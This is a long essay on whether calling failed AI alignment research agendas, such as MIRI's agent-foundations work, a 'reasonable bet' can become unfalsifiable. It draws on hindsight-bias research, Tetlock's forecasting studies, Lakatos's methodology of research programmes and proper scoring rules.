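# Whether defending failed alignment research as a reasonable bet can become unfalsifiable

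## What it means to call a failed research agenda a reasonable bet

An alignment research agenda is a sustained plan of research meant to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Researchers have pursued many such agendas since the early 2000s, and several achieved little. Supporters often reply that a failed agenda was a reasonable choice given what people knew when they chose it, since it would have mattered if AI had developed differently. This is the ex ante (Latin for "beforehand") defence, a respectable kind of argument that people also make about surgery and investments. But a supporter can offer it after any failure. If no possible observation could count against the defence, it is unfalsifiable, and nobody can use it to tell good choices from bad ones.

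One example comes from an online argument about the record of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Much of MIRI's work was on agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. A commenter wrote that MIRI had only ever had a very small chance of success, but that its work was "still a reasonable bet for at least one team to make", in case the people who believed in neural networks (programs that learn from data by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights) were all wrong. Those people turned out to be right, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

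A MIRI employee has made the same defence. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, someone asked why a rational funder should give to MIRI over other organisations. The employee, giving a personal opinion, called a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" and added that it had resulted in essentially nothing. The two claims are consistent, but a funder learns little from them without also hearing what would have made the push the wrong bet.

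Before large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, alignment researchers had to guess what kind of AI they would be aligning. Around 2005, it was reasonable to expect advanced AI to come from hand-written logical rules, neural networks, simulated evolution, a scanned human brain, or a method not yet invented. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expected milestones such as mastering the board game Go to be reached with methods that were neither hand-written logic nor neural networks. In 2016, AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that relied on neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

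The guess mattered because a lot of alignment work only makes sense for one kind of machine. Nobody can examine the inner workings of a large trained network before such networks exist, and a proof about a system of logical rules may have no bearing on a network. So a researcher could commit to one design, look for results that hold for any design, or wait. Waiting is also a bet that enough time will be left once the design becomes clear. MIRI mostly looked for general results. For example, its researchers worked on logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not had time to prove or refute. They reasoned that any machine reasoning realistically about the physical world would have to do this somehow.

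### Four claims in one

A person who says that a failed agenda was a reasonable bet is making four claims:

1. The condition of the bet, meaning the way AI would have to develop for the agenda to be useful, had a decent probability at the time.
2. The agenda would have helped if the condition had held.
3. The cost in money and researchers' time was acceptable.
4. No alternative available at the time was clearly better.

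They fit together as in any gamble. Let *p* be the probability of the condition, *q* the chance that the agenda makes the difference if the condition holds, *V* the value of that difference and *C* the cost. If the agenda is worthless when the condition fails, its expected value is

*p* × *q* × *V* − *C*

and the defence succeeds if this is positive and not clearly smaller than what the same people and money could have achieved elsewhere.

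If, for illustration, *p* is 30% and *q* is 5%, the agenda succeeds 1.5% of the time and fails the other 98.5%. It can still be an excellent bet if *V* is the prevention of a catastrophe and *C* is the salaries of a dozen mathematicians. This is how the commenter could give MIRI a very small chance of success and approve of the bet in the same sentence.

It is easy to argue only about *p*. Even if neural networks had been a dead end, agent foundations might not have saved anyone, because the mathematicians might have got no nearer to a usable result than they did in this world. The comparison with alternatives is also easy to skip. When early neural-network results led someone to ask whether MIRI should rethink its approach, one person replied by asking what else it should consider, since only one other approach was at all developed. That is a good answer if it was true at the time. But the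 commenter who called MIRI a reasonable bet also granted that one could see a missed opportunity, because MIRI might have put more into studying neural networks, or how human brains come to care about other people.

The words "at least one team" also matter, because the first team to explore a neglected possibility may find things nobody else would have found, while a tenth team adds much less. A defence that works for a single small institute may therefore fail for a whole field that followed it.

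MIRI's bet has also been described in three ways. The commenter took MIRI to be insuring against the failure of neural networks, but also largely agreed that MIRI had chosen its path to be more general than any particular route to advanced AI. Someone speaking for MIRI's side said that MIRI thought neural networks could not be aligned, so it looked for a kind of AI that could be, expecting that it would probably not find one. If MIRI bet that neural networks would fail, it lost. If it bet on results that hold for any design, those results should be useful with neural networks, which can be checked. If it bet that nobody can align a neural network, the bet is unsettled. A defender who may choose among the three after seeing how AI developed is very hard to refute.

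### Why a bad result is weak evidence

Defenders have good reason to distrust a critic who already knows how things went. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) described the experiments that made the idea famous.

Fischhoff had students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students gave a probability to each of four possible endings. Some read only the passage. The others also read a sentence stating how the event had ended, but Fischhoff assigned the four endings at random, so most of these students read a false one. The group given no ending for the war put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average,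 while students told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% in the group given no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events, and in every one, students who were told an ending gave it a higher probability than students who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

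Asking people to disregard the ending hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, but they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than people who had not been told it. In a third, 94 students tried to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A critic who asks in 2026 what MIRI should have believed in 2005 is attempting something close to this third task.

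Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage on the Gurkhas mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp setbacks, and students who had read that the British won gave this far more weight than students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Anyone who reviews the AI research of 2005 can likewise expect the neural-network papers to stand out more than that year's other promising papers.

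The exact sizes deserve some caution, because FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work, two of which failed. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, which is the most useful one for judging old decisions. Fischhoff also allowed that some of the shift might be honest learning, since an outcome can teach people something about how the world works. So a critic who now says that neural networks always had a good chance may be correct, but that alone doesn't show that people who had not yet seen the evidence judged badly.

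Outcome bias is the separate mistake of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by the information available when it was made. It can appear even when everybody agrees on the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 undergraduates rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve this patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, they rated the decision higher after a success in 44.3% of pairs and higher after a failure in 9.3%. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven still showed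 the bias.

Medical decisions can be unclear, and the physician may have known more than the students were told, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on what they described as a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his thinking at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also judged people by how the rejected option would have turned out. Taking the certain $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, and only 9.3 if it would have won. A critic who rates MIRI lower because neural networks succeeded elsewhere could be doing much the same. Baron and Hershey's finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the medical experiment, had 692 participants instead of 20 and again found that outcomes affected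 ratings.

Nate Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, used roulette to make a related point about self-criticism. He was writing after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been a large donor to effective altruism, the movement from which MIRI draws many of its supporters. In his example, a gambler bets on 32, the ball lands on 23, and the gambler says, "I should have bet on 23." Soares thought this useless because it amounts to asking for magic powers. He thought the gambler would do better to notice that the bet had a negative expected value, and better still to find the moments when they could have noticed, such as when a partner was trying to explain expected value.

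"They should have worked on neural networks" can be hindsight, like saying "I should have bet on 23" after a roulette spin. But Soares's remark also shows a limit of the ex ante defence. On a wheel with 37 pockets, a winning number pays back 36 times the stake, so every bet on a single number loses 2.7% on average, and a gambler who wins on 32 has made exactly as bad a bet as one who loses. The defence therefore needs the odds as well as the observation that good bets sometimes fail. Roulette odds follow from counting the pockets, but in 2005 nobody had a comparable way to work out the odds for the future of AI.

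Baron and Hershey described two cases in which an outcome is fair evidence about a decision. The first is when the people judging the decision know less than the decision maker did. The students in their experiments had all the same information, but people outside experiments often don't. A bad result is then some sign of bad reasoning, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead people about what he knew. The second is a series of similar decisions, whose outcomes are informative in the same way that repeated draws from an unfamiliar deck show a player how many cards are red. Both cases apply to research agendas. Outsiders rarely see all the reasons a team chose its agenda, and the team may have a motive to mislead them because it wants to keep its donors. One failed long shot is weak evidence, but if a group picks many long shots and none succeeds, its funders have a reason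 to doubt its estimates.

### Excuses that fit every outcome

The ex ante defence is at its best in a passage by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, reprinted as *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*. They warn against replacing the hard question of whether a decision was good with the easy one of whether its outcome was good. Their example is an intelligence failure, where it is obvious that the analysts' judgment was incorrect but harder to tell whether it was reasonable.

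But Tetlock had also spent almost two decades collecting examples of experts using the same defence as an excuse. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) describes how political advisers on the left and the right explained away not having foreseen Gorbachev's rise and the end of the Soviet Union. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people learn nothing, whatever the outcome. He heard similar excuses about the Iraq War. Experts said that events had almost gone their way, that they would be proved right later, or that theirs was "the right mistake to make under the circumstances".

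To find out how good such experts were, Tetlock gathered some 28,000 forecasts from 284 of them. For each question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock's measures included calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book based on the study, reports that the experts barely beat a rule that gives every outcome the same chance. The worst were those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to every subject. When a result surprised them, hedgehogs moved their beliefs only 19% as far as their own earlier odds required, while the more eclectic experts he called foxes moved 59%.

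The excuses can be reasonable, since things do sometimes almost happen and a forecaster can be right about a trend but wrong about its date. The problem was how the experts used them. Many pleaded a near miss for their own forecasts, but as Collins notes, almost nobody made the same allowance for a rival whose prediction had failed. A forecaster who took near misses seriously would also have to discount the successes that nearly went wrong. The hedgehogs who said time would prove them right held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could be vindicated in the long run.

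"The right mistake" is the excuse nearest to the ex ante defence. Experts who used it said they would rather make one kind of error than the other, which can be rational. Many people think about AI this way, and would rather prepare for a danger that never arrives than miss one that does. To test the excuse, Tetlock adjusted the scoring to favour hedgehogs who used it, but they still did worse than the foxes.

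He could do this because he had thousands of forecasts, each with a probability written down before anyone knew the outcome. Someone who founds an alignment agenda makes perhaps one or two such bets in a career, often without writing down a probability. Memory is a poor substitute for a written record. Fischhoff reports a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Tetlock's experts misremembered in the same direction.

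Learning that an agenda failed tells us little about how likely it was to succeed. In the invented example, a defender gives the agenda a 1.5% chance of paying off. Suppose a critic puts the chance at a tenth of that, 0.15%. The defender then expected failure with a probability of 98.5%, and the critic with 99.85%. A bystander who initially thought either estimate equally likely to be right should, after learning that the agenda failed, give the critic's a 50.3% chance of being right. The critic is right to call the failure predictable and the defender is right to say that it proves nothing, so they could continue the argument indefinitely.

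Judging whether a failed agenda was a reasonable bet requires evidence that would look different for a good bet and a bad one. Philosophers of science have proposed ways to tell a progressive research programme, which makes new predictions that come true, from a degenerating one, which mostly explains its failures afterwards. Forecasters use scoring rules to grade stated probabilities. But an alignment agenda may have made few predictions and stated no probabilities, and the situation it was meant for may never have arisen. In that case, it is unclear what observation would show that the agenda was a bad bet when its researchers chose it.

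## Lakatos's test for research programmes and the objections to it

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that anyone who proposes a theory should say in advance what would make them give it up. *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1970) quotes him as writing that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand." Popper considered this a matter of intellectual honesty, and he thought Marxists and Freudians failed to meet the standard because they refused to name any such criteria.

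For example, the founders of an alignment agenda could write, "We will stop if the leading AI systems are neural networks in ten years and none of our results apply to them." If both conditions were met, there would be little room to dispute that they should stop.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already pointed out a difficulty, early in the twentieth century. A theory hardly ever predicts an observation without help from other assumptions. If H is the theory, A₁ and A₂ are the other assumptions and O is the observation, the reasoning goes:

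If H, A₁ and A₂ are all true, we will observe O.
We do not observe O.
So at least one of H, A₁ and A₂ is false.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos worked in Popper's department at the London School of Economics and came to disagree with him. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) imagined astronomers testing a theory of gravity on satellites that orbit a distant radio star. Positions measured with the Jodrell Bank radio telescope contradict the theory. The astronomers can give up the theory of gravity or the theory of radio optics they used to turn the telescope's signals into positions.

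Scientists have often been right to protect the main theory. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift against more distant ones over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but the shift was too small for early instruments, and nobody detected it until 1838, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts. Astronomers who dropped a theory whenever a prediction seemed to fail would have dropped this one, and Newton's too, since Newton could not properly explain the Moon's motion when he published.

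Popper knew that no observation can conclusively disprove a theory, but he still wanted scientists to treat a well-tested refutation as final. Lakatos thought this would make them abandon their best theories. But if scientists may always blame some other assumption, they never have to give up a theory. Critics make the same complaint about the ex ante defence.

### What Lakatos judged instead

Lakatos proposed judging research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share some central claims, called the hard core, while scientists revise everything else. In Newton's programme, the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The protective belt around it consists of auxiliary assumptions, such as the masses of the planets and the way the atmosphere bends light.

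A programme also has two kinds of guidance, which Lakatos called heuristics. The negative heuristic is the rule that researchers must respond to a failed prediction by changing the belt and not the hard core. The positive heuristic is a rough plan for making those changes. For example, when a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian looks for another body that might be pulling on it.

Lakatos judges changes to the protective belt by the new predictions they produce. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version of the theory predicts something that the previous version did not, and empirically progressive if some of those new predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing.

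Two predictions by the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier show how this works. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen body, this time near the Sun. Astronomers looked for this planet, Vulcan, for decades, but it does not exist. In 1915, Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

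Le Verrier twice explained an anomaly in a planet's orbit by proposing an unseen planet. Astronomers found Neptune but never found Vulcan, and nobody could have known beforehand that one proposal would succeed and the other fail. Both were respectable because they gave astronomers a place to look. An excuse for a failed prediction can therefore be good science if it has consequences that people can check.

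Lakatos's favourite example of a successful prediction was the return of Halley's comet. In a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he said that Edmond Halley had used Newton's theory and a short stretch of the comet's path to calculate, to the minute, when it would return 72 years later. In fact, Halley noticed that comets seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same orbit, concluded that they were one comet, and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Shortly before it did, the mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues worked out how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. They expected it to pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, and were wrong by about a month.

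The example still works after the correction, and may even work better. Clairaut's group followed the positive heuristic when they changed the protective belt by adding the pull of two planets, and they announced the result before anyone could check it. No rival theory of comets produced a similar prediction.

Lakatos at first counted a prediction as novel only if nobody already knew the fact and no rival programme predicted it. This excluded Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the orbit long before. His colleague Elie Zahar suggested that a known fact should also count if the hard core was not devised to explain it, and Lakatos agreed. The amendment is useful for judging research agendas, which seldom make dramatic predictions. An agenda can still earn credit when its ideas help with a problem that its founders did not have in mind.

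Lakatos used Marxism as his example of a degenerating programme. Marxists predicted that the working class would become absolutely impoverished, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, that socialist societies would have no revolutions, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with each other. He considered these predictions bold, and all of them failed. Marxists then explained rising living standards with a theory of imperialism. They also explained why the revolution had come first to industrially backward Russia, why there were uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, and why the Soviet Union and China quarrelled. Lakatos complained that these explanations were "all cooked up after the event".

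Lakatos was hardly a neutral judge of Marxism. He had been a Stalinist official in Hungary before the regime sent him to a prison camp, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a test that Soviet Marxism would fail. But readers can check the list of failed predictions without trusting him. Some of the explanations Marxists gave later might also be true, and Russia may well have had its revolution first for the reasons they gave. Lakatos objected that the explanations always came after the event and never led to a successful new prediction.

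### Programmes that predict no observations

Research programmes in mathematics and logic do not predict physical events such as the return of a comet, so Lakatos needed another way to judge them. He worked it out in an attack on Rudolf Carnap, who had spent years developing an inductive logic, a system for calculating how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap's original aim was to show how observations can partly confirm a scientific theory.

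Lakatos thought that Carnap's programme was in trouble, although he accepted that Carnap was winning his long argument with Popper by ordinary academic standards. Carnap was careful and precise, and Popper's supposed refutations of him did not work. In *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978, first published in 1968), Lakatos observed that a successful programme always has dozens of puzzles to solve, some of which it has created itself. Researchers can be so busy with these that they move far from the original problem without noticing.

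Moving to a new problem is not always bad, because the new problem may be more interesting than the old one. Lakatos called it a degenerating problem-shift when researchers end up with less interesting problems and, in the extreme case, with "no other problems but those which one has oneself created".

A simple calculation shows how Carnap's programme could drift. Suppose that someone draws balls from an endless supply of red and white ones, and that all *n* balls so far have been red. Under one of the rules that Carnap studied, the probability that the next ball is red is

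(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

and the probability that the next *m* balls are all red is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 98 red balls, the next one is red with a probability of 99%, and the next 99 are all red with a probability of 50%. The probability that the next *m* balls are all red falls towards zero as *m* grows, so the law "every ball is red" has a probability of zero, however many red balls anyone has drawn. Scientific laws are also supposed to hold for an unlimited number of cases, so the rule gives them no support at all. Carnap replied that scientists can usually make do with the probability that the next case will fit the law, which the rule does provide. His reply is sensible, but it answers a narrower question than how probable the law itself is.

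According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling of Lakatos's case, Carnap began by asking how facts support scientific theories. To answer that, he had to solve several sub-problems, which led to sub-problems of their own. He solved enough of them for the programme to look healthy to its supporters, but he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

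Groves (2015) disputed the verdict and defended Carnap's programme in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, then followed it with a paper titled *Lakatos's criticism of Carnapian inductive logic was mistaken*. The dispute is hard to settle because whether a programme's later problems are "less interesting" is a matter of judgment, and the people who understand those problems best are mostly the people working on them, who are likely to find them interesting.

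A detour can also be the right way to go. In the 1980s, number theorists who wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem turned to a conjecture about elliptic curves, which looks like a different subject. But in 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from the conjecture, and in the 1990s Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved enough of the conjecture to establish the theorem. Few programmes can prove that their new problem leads back to the original one, but other people can at least ask their members to argue that it does, and can judge the argument without finding the new problem interesting.

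This makes the problem-shift a better test than novel facts for mathematical alignment work such as agent foundations. A theorem about ideal reasoning yields no predictions about next year's AI systems, so a critic who insists on novel predictions would have to reject the work from the start, and the rest of pure mathematics too. The critic can look for a problem-shift with only an early statement of the problem and the later papers. Suppose that a group sets out to make powerful machines do what people intend, moves on to assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and then spends five years on how quickly one algorithm for doing this converges. The critic can ask how a result about convergence would help make machines do what people intend. If the group's only answer is that it would help with the next paper, the programme has probably degenerated.

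The test also works whichever way AI develops, because whether a group drifted away from its own problem does not depend on whether neural networks succeeded.

### How long to wait

Lakatos insisted that a degenerating programme can recover, and a case studied by his own student became an example. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, examined two programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in average IQ. He judged that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with the hereditary one. In 1987, James Flynn reported large IQ gains between generations in 14 nations. Heredity could not explain such large differences between people and their children or grandchildren, so the environmental programme took the lead 13 years after Urbach had called it degenerating.

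Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend thought that recoveries like this made the test useless. In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, he pointed out that what looks like degeneration may be the beginning of a much longer advance. The test therefore has practical force only with a time limit, but any limit is arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Without a limit, Feyerabend wrote, Lakatos's standards are a "verbal ornament". We could use them to call a programme degenerating, but they would never require anyone to abandon it.

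The objection applies directly to failed agendas. Tetlock's experts liked to say that time would prove them right, and a test with no deadline would let them keep saying so indefinitely.

Lakatos answered his critics in a note reprinted in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978). He thought they had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do about it. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival overtakes it. Lakatos wrote that a risky game can be perfectly rational, and "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". The scientist must not deny the programme's poor record, and the scores of the rival programmes must be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

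Lakatos added that people who stick with a degenerating programme have less freedom than it seems, because they will mostly have to persist in private. He thought journal editors should refuse their papers, and "[r]esearch foundations, too, should refuse money." He granted that such decisions require common sense and must be open to appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder Lakatos, who declined to advise scientists or grant-giving agencies, and calls Feyerabend's dilemma "still, very much, an open problem". In his surviving letters to Feyerabend, Lakatos threatened to take him to pieces but did not offer a counterargument.

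Lakatos's reply does not adequately answer Feyerabend's question, "why not wait a little longer?" He never says when staying with a programme becomes irrational, so an honest person may stay forever. The reply works much better as advice to funders, who can answer that the money could go to somebody else. A funder only has to show that another use of the money now looks better, not that the programme cannot recover.

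Feyerabend could correctly reply that a funder who followed this advice in 1974 would have stopped funding work on the environmental explanation of IQ shortly before it succeeded. Funders who act on the score will sometimes make this mistake. Funders who never withdraw support also make mistakes, but these are harder to see because nobody hears about the research they had no money left to support.

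Lakatos's advice that journal editors refuse papers from a degenerating programme is harder to defend. If every journal did this, the public record of the programme's successes and failures would stop being accurate, and a recovery could go unnoticed. Lakatos wanted such papers refused because they mostly repeat the old position or explain away counterevidence with verbal adjustments. An editor can reject papers for doing that and still publish one from the same programme that makes a new prediction.

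His point about honesty matters most for the ex ante defence. Lakatos does not object to someone who backs a long shot, admits that it is one, and reports how it is going. The MIRI employee who said in public that a research push had resulted in essentially nothing meets this standard. A group that privately thought its chances were 2% while telling donors that it was close to a solution would not. Critics can check for this by comparing what a group told its supporters with what it had achieved by then. But an honest bet can still be a bad one, just as people can be frank about the terrible odds of a lottery ticket and still waste their money on it.

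### Worth working on and likely to be true

Lakatos offered little guidance for choosing a programme at the start. He thought critics should treat new programmes leniently because they may take decades to get going, and that people can be wise only after the event. But an ex ante defence is usually about the start, when the programme has no record to judge.

The American philosopher Larry Laudan addressed this in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) by separating the decision to accept a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from the decision to pursue it, which means spending time working on it. Laudan thought scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems, and that it is rational to pursue the one that is currently solving them fastest. Suppose an old tradition has solved 100 problems and solves one more each year, while a new one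 has solved five and solves four more each year. A scientist can rely on the old tradition for calculations and still spend every working day on the new one. One of Laudan's examples was John Dalton's atomic theory, which interested chemists in the early 1800s more for its promise than for what it had already explained.

Philosophers now call this quality pursuit-worthiness. Will Fleisher's *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022) discusses features that can make a theory worth working on without being evidence that it is true, such as being easy to test or suggesting new experiments. In the nineteenth century, Charles Sanders Peirce had already noted that an unlikely hypothesis may deserve to be tested first if the test takes few resources, because scientists can then deal with it quickly.

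People may even work on a theory because they expect it to fail. Lakatos mentions that Newton developed Descartes's theory, in which whirlpools of fluid carry the planets around the Sun, to show that it contradicted Kepler's laws. An alignment team could similarly work on a popular proposal until it finds exactly where the proposal fails.

The ex ante defence is that MIRI's research was worth pursuing at the time. MIRI's supporters did not need to believe that neural networks would fail, only that the possibility deserved some people's time. Showing that neural networks were always the more likely route therefore does not refute them, and pointing out that MIRI's theorems are correct does not defend them, because a correct theorem can still be a waste of effort. Critics and supporters both have to argue about the four claims that make up the defence.

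Philosophers probably cannot supply general criteria for which research is worth pursuing. Jamie Shaw, in *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022), draws on Feyerabend to challenge even minimal criteria, since scientists have sometimes benefited from work on proposals that looked unpromising. Laudan's measure, the rate of progress, cannot be applied to a new agenda that has not yet solved anything.

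But researchers make this kind of bet repeatedly. A group that starts an agenda in 2005 and stops in 2020 has decided about 15 times to continue for another year. By 2010 it has a record, and its members can ask how many of the agenda's problems they have solved and whether those problems still bear on the original one. A critic can judge each renewal by what people knew that year, which avoids much of the unfairness of hindsight. The critic may then find that the bet was reasonable in 2005 but no longer reasonable in 2015.

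### When the world is the auxiliary assumption

Popper, Lakatos and Laudan were writing about people who try to describe the world or solve intellectual problems. The people behind an alignment agenda promise something more practical, which is that their work will help if AI develops in a certain way. Their promise can be put in Duhem's form:

If the approach is sound, AI develops as the bet requires, and the researchers have enough time, the work will help make advanced AI do what people intend. The work did not help, so the approach is unsound, AI developed differently than the bet required, or the researchers ran out of time.

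A supporter who says the world turned out differently than expected is blaming an auxiliary assumption to protect the hard core, the claim that the approach is sound. This excuse is better in one respect than the Marxist ones Lakatos criticized, because it may be obviously true. For example, if a bet required advanced AI to be built without neural networks, everyone can see that the condition failed.

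When Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet, he gave astronomers something new to look for. A supporter who blames the failed condition leaves less to look for than before, because nobody will now see the approach tried in the situation it was meant for. The hard core, now the claim that the approach would have worked, cannot be refuted, but it also has no support.

Lakatos distinguished several kinds of ad hoc repair, which help show when the excuse "the world turned out differently" is acceptable. The emptiest kind leads to no new predictions, and the excuse is of this kind if the supporter will not say what else follows from it.

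Often the excuse does imply something that people can check. If an agenda failed only because neural networks won, its researchers should have been solving the problems they had set themselves until then, since neural networks don't stop anyone from proving theorems. The success of neural networks can explain why nobody uses a group's results, but not why the group has none. If the record shows that the work had stalled years earlier, the excuse was testable and false, like the hypothesis that the planet Vulcan existed.

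Lakatos also objected to repairs that fit the facts but did not come from the programme's own plan. The equivalent in alignment research is citing a condition that nobody mentioned until it had failed. A group can fairly defend its work as insurance against neural networks not working if it described the work that way in its first year, but not if it first did so after neural networks had succeeded.

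Alignment researchers can also argue that a catastrophe may be at stake, which Newton's followers could not. With a large enough *V* in the formula *p* × *q* × *V* − *C*, this argument could excuse any agenda. But rival alignment agendas are mostly meant to prevent the same catastrophe, so *V* is about the same for each and does not help anyone choose between them. With a fixed budget, the choice depends roughly on *p* × *q* / *C*, the chance of making the difference per dollar or year of work. An agenda with a 1% chance for $10 million is then a worse buy than one with a 1% chance for $2 million, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

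Researchers can revise *q*, the chance that the agenda makes the difference if its condition holds, as they see how the work is going. It is harder to judge *p*, the probability that the condition holds, once the condition has failed, because it could have failed whether *p* was 30% or 3%.

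## How to score a bet whose condition never came about

Suppose that a group spent ten years preparing for advanced AI that works without neural networks, and that nobody ever built such an AI. Supporters who call this a good bet are claiming that

*p* × *q* × *V* > *C* + *R*

The first four symbols still stand for the probability of the condition, the chance of success if it holds, the value of success and the cost. *R* is the net return on the best alternative use of the same people and money.

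Critics can look up *C* in the accounts afterwards. They can also see whether the condition held, though a single outcome is only weak evidence about *p*. If somebody else pursued the alternative, their results give a rough idea of *R*. But *q* concerns what would have happened if the condition had held, which nobody observed, and *V* concerns a catastrophe that the agenda never had the chance to prevent.

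### Better than nothing is too easy

If *V* is infinite, as it may seem to be when human extinction is at stake, the left side of the inequality is infinite for any agenda with a chance of success, however small. If the alternative also has some chance of preventing extinction, *R* is infinite too, and the inequality no longer helps anyone choose between them.

A large finite value causes nearly the same trouble. Let *V* be $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, and let *C* be $10 million. Compared with doing nothing, where *R* is zero, the agenda is worth funding if *p* × *q* is more than one in ten million. Nobody can tell whether a research agenda has a chance of one in ten million or one in ten billion. In the 2019 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock said that people tend to either ignore very small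 probabilities or dramatically overweight them. He added that a sponsor who wanted to check such forecasts against events would need a lot of patience.

*V* doesn't affect the comparison between two agendas. With a *p* of 30% and a *q* of 5%, the first agenda has a 1.5% chance of success, which is 150,000 times the chance required to beat doing nothing. But if the same $10 million could have funded an agenda with a *p* of 60% and a *q* of 4%, that agenda would have had a 2.4% chance and been the better choice. Showing only that an agenda was better than doing nothing therefore does very little to support it.

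### Grading a probability

If the group wrote down a value for *p*, a critic can grade it with a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The most common one is the Brier score. As Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, explain, it adds up the squared differences between the forecasts and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. For a single yes-or-no question, the simplest version is

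(*r* − *o*)²

where *r* is the reported probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, used Brier scores to pick the winner among five university groups that forecast hundreds of political and economic events between 2011 and 2015.

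The squaring matters. Suppose that a researcher believes the condition has a 30% chance. Her expected Brier penalty for reporting *r* is

0.3 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.7 × *r*² = (*r* − 0.3)² + 0.21

which is lowest when she reports exactly 30%. If the penalty were the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4*r*, and she would do best to report 0%. A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier rule is proper, and the plain distance is not.

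The logarithmic rule is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(*x*), where *x* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is much harsher on overconfidence, since a forecaster who gave 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. The difference between two forecasters' penalties is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favours one of them over the other.

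Say that a supporter gave the condition 30%, a critic gave it 5%, and it did not come about. The supporter's Brier penalty is 0.09 and the critic's is 0.0025. Under the logarithmic rule they are 0.36 and 0.05. The critic had put 95% on what happened and the supporter 70%, so the outcome favours the critic by

0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.36 to 1.

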